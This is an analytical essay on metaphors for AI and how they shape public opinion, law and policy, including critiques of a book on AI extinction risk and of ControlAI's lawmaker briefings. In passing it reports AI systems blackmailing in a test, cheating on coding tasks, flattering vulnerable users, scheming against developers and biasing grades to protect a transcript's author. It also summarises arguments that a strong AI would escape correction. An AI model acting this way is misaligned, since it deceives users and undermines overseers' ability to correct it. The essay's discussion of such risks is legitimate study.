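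*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) asked 12,933 Americans for "the best metaphor for how AI works". The researchers recruited about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like" and gave a reason. Software grouped similar answers, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20, which covered about 90% of the 11,790 usable answers. The table shows eleven of these 20 groups.

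| Comparison | Share of answers | What people had in mind | Trend over the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | A calculator, an engine, a Swiss Army knife | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | Human-level thinking, sometimes without emotions | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Google, but with an answer instead of links | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Someone who does tasks and makes some mistakes | Rose |
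| Robot | 8% | Anything from a warehouse machine to the Terminator | Rose |
| Child | 4% | A learner who absorbs whatever is around it | Rose |
| Genie | 4% | A granter of wishes, a wizard, a fortune teller | No clear change |
| Friend | 2% | Someone who knows a lot but isn't always reliable | Rose |
| Animal | 2% | A dog in training, a tame wolf | No clear change |
| God | 1% | Something that knows everything | Rose |
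| Thief | 0.5% | Someone who steals writing, art or jobs | No clear change |

Leong was partly right, since "tool" was one of the two most common answers, but only a tenth of people gave it, and far fewer compared AI to a child. No single comparison dominates, so a speaker can't assume that everyone in an audience needs to be talked out of the same one.

None of the 20 groups was about aliens, gorillas or nuclear weapons. The animals were mostly pets. One participant wrote that AI is like a dog, gentle and loving, except that you don't know whether it may suddenly bite. Cotra drew the same lesson from a chimpanzee, but this participant's animal is closer to Barnett's golden retriever. Other participants chose a dog because it can be trained and wants to please, so naming the animal evidently doesn't determine what a listener will conclude from it.

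The question, about how AI works, probably drew fewer frightening answers than one about its dangers would have. The survey is also more than two years old. Making Science Public (2025), a blog, catalogued AI metaphors in August 2024 and found that most emphasised wonder, usefulness and potential.

### Changes over time and between groups

During the survey, the share of metaphors that treated AI as human-like grew by 34%. Cheng and colleagues measured this with a language model that calculated whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in a sentence such as "AI is a teacher". A measure of the metaphors' warmth rose by 41%, while a measure of competence fell by 8%. These two scores depend on how close a metaphor is in meaning to lists of words, and they can be wrong, as when "Shoddy thief" counted as warm.

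The mix of participants also changed. White participants made up 74% of the first month's sample but only 56% to 64% of each sample in 2024, and non-white participants tended to give warmer and more human-like metaphors. Part of the trend may therefore come from who took the survey, unless the researchers' weighting fully corrected for this shift. They checked their samples against national figures and called them representative. Participants were also unusually well educated, with about two-thirds holding at least a bachelor's degree.

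Women and non-binary people, whom the researchers grouped together, gave metaphors that were more human-like but less warm than men's, and they trusted AI less. Non-white participants compared AI to a genie or a god more often than white participants did, and they trusted it more. People over 38 more often compared AI to a friend and trusted it more, while younger people more often compared it to a search engine, a mirror or a child.

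### Why the link with trust is a correlation

People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. The paper's abstract says that metaphors and the perceptions behind them "strongly predict" trust, and cites a model that explains 21% of the variation in trust between people. But age, gender, race and use of AI tools alone account for 12 of those 21 percentage points. The 20 kinds of metaphor add 3 points, and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence add another 6. The metaphors add only 2 points in predicting willingness to adopt AI.

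Even these links don't show that a metaphor changes anyone's trust, because participants chose their own metaphors. An illustrator who thinks AI companies copied her work may distrust AI first and call it a thief afterwards. Finding a chatbot useful may lead someone both to trust it and to call it a friend. Participants also explained their metaphors, so a person who wrote that AI is like a wise friend who gives very helpful advice had already partly answered the question about trust. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causes. When Hou and colleagues assigned human-like wording at random, the evidence on most measures favoured no effect.

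### Fifty-five descriptions and five routes into policy

Experts and officials use rather different comparisons. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), a review by Matthijs Maas, lists 55 "analogies" from expert, policy and public debate. Many, such as "software" and "driver of global catastrophic or existential risk", are literal descriptions in the sense used here. Maas did not count how often people use each one, but his list includes aliens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that these comparisons come more from people who write about AI than from their audiences.

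Maas also notes which policy questions each description raises. Someone who thinks of AI as an animal may ask who is liable when it does damage, while someone who thinks of it as a nuclear weapon may ask how to stop it from spreading, or how to get it before a rival does.

He describes five stages at which a comparison can affect what happens to a technology. Some of his examples show an effect much better than others.

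| Stage | Example | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The phrase "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled one | Plausible, but engineers may have had other reasons to stay |
| Research | Likening software code to legal text encouraged legal scholars to study it | Plausible |
| Setting the agenda | Stress on gruesome injuries helped campaigns to ban blinding lasers and landmines | Plausible, though injuries are literal examples and not analogies |
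| Making policy | The US military treated "cyberspace" as another domain of war, like land or sea, and gained a larger role in cybersecurity | The term and the new Cyber Command are on record, but the military also had practical reasons to defend networks |
| Laws and courts | American judges treated search engines like newspapers | Strong, because judges gave the comparison as a reason |

Court cases provide the best evidence because judges publish their reasoning. A judge may still decide first and find a suitable comparison later.

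### The bookshop that changed sides

Early internet law shows how much can depend on the choice of comparison. American defamation law already treated publishers and booksellers differently. A newspaper is responsible for what it prints, while a bookshop, which can't read everything it stocks, is generally liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a book was defamatory.

In 1991 a court had to decide which rule applied to CompuServe, an online service that carried a newsletter accused of defamation. The newsletter's publisher uploaded it directly, and CompuServe did not review it first. According to Internet Library, a collection of internet-law decisions, the court called the service "in essence an electronic, for profit library". Its reasoning was roughly this:

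1. A library or bookshop can't check everything it carries, so it isn't liable for defamation it has no reason to know about.
2. CompuServe also carried a vast number of publications that it couldn't feasibly check.
3. Therefore CompuServe wasn't liable for the newsletter.

Four years later the brokerage Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy, a rival service, over posts on its message board. The Digital Media Law Project explains that the court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it had content guidelines, software that screened for offensive language, and moderators. According to Quartz (2026), deleting some posts had made Prodigy liable for every message it missed. A service was now safer if it ignored its forums than if it tried to moderate them. Neither comparison fitted Prodigy well, since a newspaper chooses every article in advance and a bookshop doesn't cross out passages in its books.

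Congress responded to the conflicting rulings with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, according to the digital-rights group EFF. The 1996 law protects online services from liability for what their users post.

The bookshop comparison had protected CompuServe, but it was soon used against AOL. A prankster posted Kenneth Zeran's home phone number on AOL, and at one point Zeran was receiving threatening calls every two minutes. AOL removed the post when he complained, but similar ones followed. As JD Supra recounts, Zeran argued that AOL was a distributor like a bookshop and not a publisher like a newspaper. A bookshop can be liable once it knows that a book is defamatory, and AOL knew about the posts because Zeran had told it. He lost because the court read Section 230 as protecting distributors too, so the comparison couldn't help him even if it was accurate.

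The newspaper comparison has also helped a company accused of suppressing political writing. Pro-democracy activists sued Baidu, a Chinese search engine, for leaving their writings out of its results. In 2014 a federal court likened the choice of results to an editor's judgement and dismissed the case. Nicol (2014), in *Baidu's Political Censorship is Protected by First Amendment, but Raises Broader Issues*, calls the opinion the most thorough yet on search engine bias and notes that it protects search engines even when they censor political speech.

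Legal scholars disagree about how much the comparison mattered. In an exchange of essays published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Heather Whitney warned against relying heavily on such analogies, and Genevieve Lakier thought cable companies were a closer match than newspapers. Eric Goldman defended the newspaper analogy but argued that search engines' free-speech rights hardly depend on it, in which case Baidu would probably have won anyway.

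### Two ways to describe an image generator

Lawsuits over AI image generators led to a similar contest. Artists who sued over Stable Diffusion and Midjourney called them "sophisticated collage tools". Maas reports that critics of this description preferred to compare the AI to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, a comparison that leads to different rules.

| Step | Collage tool | Art inspector |
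|---|---|---|
| The familiar case | Someone cuts up copies of pictures and pastes the pieces together | Someone measures pictures and keeps only the measurements |
| What carries over to AI | The model stores compressed copies of its training images and recombines them | The model learns general facts about images without storing copies |
| Legal conclusion | The company has infringed the artists' copyright | Copyright law doesn't cover the training, or permits it as fair use |

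Barnett's complaint that speakers choose the comparison that suits them applies to both sides. But in court each side can challenge the other's comparison, which makes it clear that they disagree about a fact, namely what a model retains from the pictures it trains on. Engineers can investigate that without using the collage comparison. A judge who accepted the comparison without asking what the model retains would be accepting a technical claim that Maas's sources dispute.

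Chatbots pose the same kind of problem under Section 230. The law may protect the company that runs a chatbot if the chatbot is like a search engine pointing to other people's material, but the company may be liable for what the chatbot produces if it is more like an author. Maas treated this as an open question in 2023, so the consequences he describes are plausible but not documented.

### Sputnik and the AI race

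In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026), Boine makes the stronger claim that stories often drive AI policy. Her first case begins with AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat leading players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called these defeats China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 spurred the American space programme. In 2018 an article in *Wired* cited Lee and warned of an "AI Cold War". In 2021 a commission set up by Congress complained that the Go result had shocked other nations into action but not the United States.

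Lee used Sputnik to explain China's reaction, but Boine's quotations show American writers using the same history within a few years to discuss what America should do. It is harder to show that the comparison caused any policy. China published its national AI plan two months after the 2017 match, but Canada had already published one, and the Chinese plan mentioned neither the United States nor the Cold War. The American commission recommended spending on computer chips, and Congress approved $52 billion in subsidies in 2022. But the commission had a separate reason for its recommendation, because the United States depended on chips made in Taiwan, 110 miles from mainland China. It even cautioned that, unlike the rivals in the space race, the United States and China were "not operating in parallel lanes."

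Boine's second case, the European Union's AI Act, involves real incidents more than analogies. When officials began work on the law, the well-known scandals concerned biased or faulty algorithms, such as an Amazon tool that marked down women's job applications and a Dutch system that wrongly flagged families as benefit cheats. The law's list of high-risk uses closely resembles those scandals. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, the strictest for models presumed risky because their training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Boine points out that a companion chatbot can harm a teenager even if it falls below that threshold and isn't on the list. The match between the scandals and the list is good evidence that memorable cases influenced the law, though legislators might have chosen many of the same uses anyway. Replacing analogies with real incidents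 therefore wouldn't remove the risk of planning for the wrong danger.

Nuclear weapons may be the comparison most easily used against people who warn about AI. A speaker who mentions them to argue for caution also reminds listeners that countries raced to build them, and listeners who fear a rival may conclude that their own country should hurry. Maas includes such races among the ideas the comparison brings up. Neither he nor Boine documents a warning about AI risk backfiring this way.

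## How a book, a talk and briefings of lawmakers used comparisons

Readers, lecture audiences and politicians rarely publish their reasons for accepting a comparison, the way judges do. So real campaigns show which comparisons communicators choose and what critics object to, but not whether a comparison changed anyone's mind. The fullest example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. They argue that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth as a side effect of pursuing goals that nobody intended.

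### Aliens, stones and dragons

Nearly every chapter of the book opens with an allegory or is itself a story, as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals includes about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens observing Earth and at least 1,400 words about Galvanic, an invented company that trains an AI called Mink. One of the book's three parts is entirely a story about an AI called Sable.

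Mink and Sable are AI systems, so their stories are literal messages in the sense used here, like the paperclip maximizer, though critics tend to group them with the parables and analogies. A reader can dismiss the comparison to aliens by saying that AI isn't like them, but to dismiss Sable's story they have to argue that events wouldn't go that way.

In one of the book's shortest comparisons, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI with strange goals wouldn't happen to create a future full of flourishing people, any more than humans happen to build every house with a prime number of stones. Builders care about other things, so a prime number would be a coincidence. The literal claim is that an AI will look after people only if it cares about them or if doing so is the best way to get something else it wants. The comparison makes this easy to see, but it gives no reason to think that AI won't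 care about people. The two cases also differ because developers train AI systems to be helpful, and builders get no similar training to count stones.

The book's online supplement uses a comparison with dragons to answer the objection that AI may improve slowly enough for people to fix problems along the way. If you tried to enslave unfriendly dragons, how fast they grew would hardly matter, because once mature they would "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Likewise, correcting weak AI systems helps only if the corrections still hold once the systems are strong enough to resist.

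Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. They add that developers made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. The second reply is better because it is about AI, though it doesn't show that the same approach would work on a system able to defeat its makers. The dragon comparison doesn't help with that question either, because calling the dragons unfriendly already implies a bad outcome.

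### Why they write this way

Yudkowsky and Soares come close to explaining why they use parables in a few remarks, though a search found no passage where they do so directly. After the line about stones, they write that they could end the chapter there but have learned from decades of experience that people find "this bitter pill" hard to swallow. They then answer objections, for example that an AI might trade with humans or keep them as pets.

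Yudkowsky had earlier written that a clear argument must start "from what the audience already knows or accepts", and that explainers usually go back one step when they need to go back two or more. García Martínez, who briefs politicians for the campaign group ControlAI, quotes this rule in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. An explainer can follow it with either an analogy or a literal explanation that has more steps.

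Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a different motive, which is that MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious, focus-group-tested messages and might turn against AI if someone made the case clearly and without hedging. This motive explains the book's title better than its use of a conversation between two aliens.

### Squirrels, sugar and flattery

Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on a comparison with human evolution, which they set out at length in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the supplement. Squirrels hide nuts for the winter, but probably not as part of a plan to survive and have young. Their ancestors had to survive winter long before any squirrel could have understood such a plan, so natural selection favoured a simple urge to hide nuts. People like sugar for a similar reason. Sweetness used to be a good sign of nutrition, and a liking for it was much easier to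 evolve than an understanding of nutrition would have been. Now that people can make whatever tastes best, the same liking leads them to eat things that harm them.

Current AI systems learn by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a model in many small steps to improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this also strengthens whatever tendency improves the score soonest, even a crude one that the developers didn't want. In their example, developers wanted helpful chatbots, but training often rewarded flattery, and some chatbots went on flattering people who were losing touch with reality.

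Stated literally, the claim is that training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. "Do what really helps" and "do what makes people say you helped" fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine which one the AI learns. This argument doesn't need the comparison with squirrels, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't treat biology as essential. They expect any method of growing a superintelligence to run into trouble, including methods with no parallel in nature. But they also write that humans play the role of natural selection in developing AI, which invites readers to assume many more similarities between evolution and AI training.

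*What makes you think people can build superhuman AI when they don't even understand intelligence?* uses evolution for another purpose. Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it, so companies might build superhuman AI without understanding it either. This argument is safer because it only has to show that something is possible, which a single case can do.

The comparison with squirrels and sugar has to support the much stronger conclusion that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) had already criticised comparisons between evolution and AI training. Barnett and colleagues add that natural selection can change only genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every part of the network directly. They prefer to compare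 training with growing up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest. Someone raised there will very probably come to condemn it too, so in this comparison training does produce the intended preference.

One side's squirrel example shows that selection can produce an urge nobody aimed for, and the other side's moneylending example shows that upbringing can instil the intended value. Neither example shows how often AI training will produce each kind of result.

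Collier makes a separate objection in *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine Asterisk. The book stresses that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and treats this as a reason to expect them to have strange goals. But Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he assumed people would design AI by hand. If the conclusion holds either way, the comparison with growing things can't be the main reason to believe it.

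### What reviewers made of the parables

The actor Stephen Fry wrote, in an endorsement included in Soares's announcement *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, that the pair's "brilliant gift for analogy, metaphor and parable" clarified the subject better than any other book he had read on it. Endorsements exist to sell books, so this is weak evidence. An independent reader wrote in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* that he had wanted a simple, clear version of Yudkowsky's argument and felt he had mostly got one.

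In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a reviewer who often finds the pair's writing on AI annoying liked the audiobook and found the narrator's performance of the parables hilarious. The reviewer still objected to the argument, saying the book slides between claiming that AI built with techniques like today's would kill everyone and claiming that any superhuman AI would.

The best argument for the parables came from a commenter on *Too Many Metaphors*, a LessWrong post about Yudkowsky's debates and interviews. He had found ideas such as optimisation completely new and hard to understand, and said the field's metaphors and parables had given him the intuitions he needed. His testimony is about understanding, which structure mapping predicts an analogy should improve. However, he had become interested enough to join the forum, and people put off by the parables are unlikely to comment there.

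The post contains evidence for both sides. Its writer had listened to a four-hour debate in which Yudkowsky compared AI to European settlers in America, and reported that members of his project group cited such comparisons as a reason to dismiss Yudkowsky. He recommended sticking to the core arguments, but when he tried this with his father, his father concluded only that it is risky to give powerful tools to people with different values. The writer then explained that the AI itself might have the wrong goals, and added that people who build a highway through an anthill don't hate the ants but don't care about them either. That helped, though he had corrected the literal explanation at the same time.

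Literal wording can also fail. The same writer had summed up the problem in terms of AI systems' "utility functions", and a commenter pointed out that current systems don't have these in the technical sense. The commenter thought the public wouldn't know the term and experts would consider the statement false.

Barnett and colleagues make the strongest objection to the book's parables. They argue that when an allegory takes the place of a premise, readers can't tell exactly what the claim is or what evidence would count against it. Collier found a premise of this kind. She thinks the book's claim that humanity will get only one chance to make superhuman AI safe depends on AI improving so abruptly that experience with earlier systems is of little use. By her account, the book gives this abrupt improvement two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky denied that his argument depends on it.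 If she is right, plainer prose wouldn't repair the argument, but it might make the missing support easier to notice.

Barnett and his co-authors have an interest in the outcome because they founded Mechanize. They say critics expect the company's work to destroy the world. They rely on comparisons themselves. They liken a friendly chatbot to a colleague who brings cookies to the office and could, in theory, be planning to poison everyone. They liken a moderately powerful AI to Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over the world.

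Yudkowsky and Soares used real examples as well as parables. Their supplement lists six kinds of AI behaviour, including blackmail by a Claude model in a test and cheating on coding tasks, as evidence that AI systems have "alien" drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are recognisably human. A commenter on their essay thought this missed the point, because a single person with superhuman intelligence might be dangerous too. If the commenter is right, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument may not need the claim that AI is alien, and including it gave critics an easy target.

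Other critics complained of opposite faults. Transformer's *Book Review* called the book "such a chore to read", while a forum user, in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was disappointed by "a completely abstract argument". The user had hoped to learn in detail how modern AI systems work. The book is full of aliens and invented companies, but a scene between two aliens, however easy to picture, doesn't explain those systems.

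Miller (2025) opened his own *Book Review* with a parable about an adventurer who finds a sealed brass vessel. His main complaint was that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. In a note to a Changing Lanes repost of the review, he acknowledged new evidence that this might be starting to happen. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts, and they graded positively about 74% of the time when told that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but 3% of the time when told that a positive grade would lead to it. He is only one reader, but an experiment on AI systems led him to qualify a criticism that the book had not resolved.

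Most of these reviewers already knew the debate, and Collier says the book wasn't written for people like her. Their reviews are better evidence about the argument's quality than about its effect on newcomers.

### A talk at Harvard

There is a record of how one audience's views changed. On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case made in the book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after. For one question, they chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, for how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

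The average estimate, calculated using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
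| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers moved more. The fall among experts comes from only two people. Kestin had raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values, and he and Soares suggest that experts could get more out of them. Experts may also have already known the arguments, or may dislike this kind of talk, like the specialists Gates and Burns surveyed.

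These results are weak evidence about the general public. The audience chose to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About half of the roughly 180 people present didn't complete both surveys. The study had no control group, and people who have just heard a warning may feel they ought to report more worry, even anonymously. Soares both gave the talk and co-authored the study. People also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, so those who found the talk surprising might have remembered knowing less than they did.

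The newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. But a fluent speaker can also raise people's confidence. Nobody tested whether the newcomers could explain the argument or had picked up false ideas about AI.

Chris Leong might expect this pattern if analogies help people who are new to the subject, but one would equally expect it if newcomers learn more from any good explanation. The study doesn't list the comparisons Soares used. A public recording would allow someone to list them, but everyone in the room heard the same talk, so even with a complete list, no one could separate the effect of the comparisons from that of the evidence, the questions or Soares himself.

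### Briefing lawmakers

Communicators have used shorter comparisons when speaking to politicians. In testimony to the US Senate, Russell (2023) said that the problem with AI is its competence, and compared this to the problem a person faces when playing chess against a stronger program. The comparison is limited to one aspect, as Boaz Barak recommends, and shows that a machine can beat people without hating them. It also has the unusual advantage that a chess program is itself a kind of AI. However, it doesn't show that an AI would work against us.

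ControlAI has published the most detailed account of briefings of lawmakers. Between late 2024 and May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies, usually with a colleague. She estimates that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots occasionally. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes.

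She opens with the 2023 statement on extinction risk instead of a comparison, and lets politicians read the names of the scientists and company heads who signed it. If she began by saying herself that AI could cause extinction, they would ask how, and she thinks she lacks the authority to convince them alone. She then explains what worries the signatories. When discussing loss of control, she uses a study of AI models that schemed against their developers' instructions and a video that runs under two minutes.

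Comparisons come in at two points. One supports a demand for regulation:

1. AI is comparable to other high-risk industries.
2. Those industries must meet strict safety standards.
3. Therefore AI should too.

García Martínez compares AI to bridges, medicines and aircraft. These comparisons are less likely than the chimpanzee analogy to mislead people about AI, because AI has to resemble a bridge only in the harm that a failure could do. She says that politicians usually understand the point and that an example can help. But she warns that the conversation may drift to the example's own field, which wastes limited time in a 45-minute meeting. None of the experiments on metaphor measured this drift, since people reading a printed message can't change the subject.

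Her other comparison is the slogan "AI is grown, not built", which she follows with a literal explanation. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but AI systems learn from data, and inspecting them reveals little about how they work. She values the slogan because politicians have to justify their support to constituents and colleagues in their own words. A slogan that is easy to remember and repeat could help them do that even if it persuades nobody in the meeting.

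Alon Torres offers a one-page sheet for meetings with American legislators. It draws on resources from ControlAI and PauseAI and includes "key analogies" and "memorable phrases". Sheets like this can turn one speaker's habitual comparison into a standard one without anyone having tested it.

ControlAI's main evidence of success is that one in three lawmakers who met with García Martínez and her colleagues agreed to support its campaign, which she points out is a better sign than polite feedback. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a later assessment by lgonza and a co-author, reports 125 supporters by May 2026, from more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of previously uncommitted politicians signed after a meeting. Both writers belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they declare the conflict of interest. By March 2026 ControlAI (2026) had briefed 279 lawmakers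 across several countries.

The signatures are public, so the total is probably reliable, but the politicians' reasons for signing are less clear. The campaign statement says that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called for making extinction risk a priority. It also says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation. A politician could sign because they trust the experts or want technology companies regulated, without following any argument about how people might lose control of AI. An estimated five to ten signed solely because of emails from constituents.

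lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and conclude that it recruited politicians unusually fast. Even if that is right, it can't show which part of a briefing worked. García Martínez also credits persistent follow-up, remembering people's names and letting politicians talk. Politicians who accept a meeting may be more sympathetic than those who don't, and there is no group of meetings without the comparisons.

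ControlAI could create one fairly easily. García Martínez advises campaigners to keep about 80% of a pitch fixed and experiment with the rest. Her colleagues could toss a coin before each meeting to decide whether to mention bridges and aircraft, then compare how many politicians signed with and without the comparisons. With 160 meetings and about half of the politicians signing, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 22 percentage points. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more meetings or a more sensitive measure than signatures, such as whether a staffer can explain the argument a week later.
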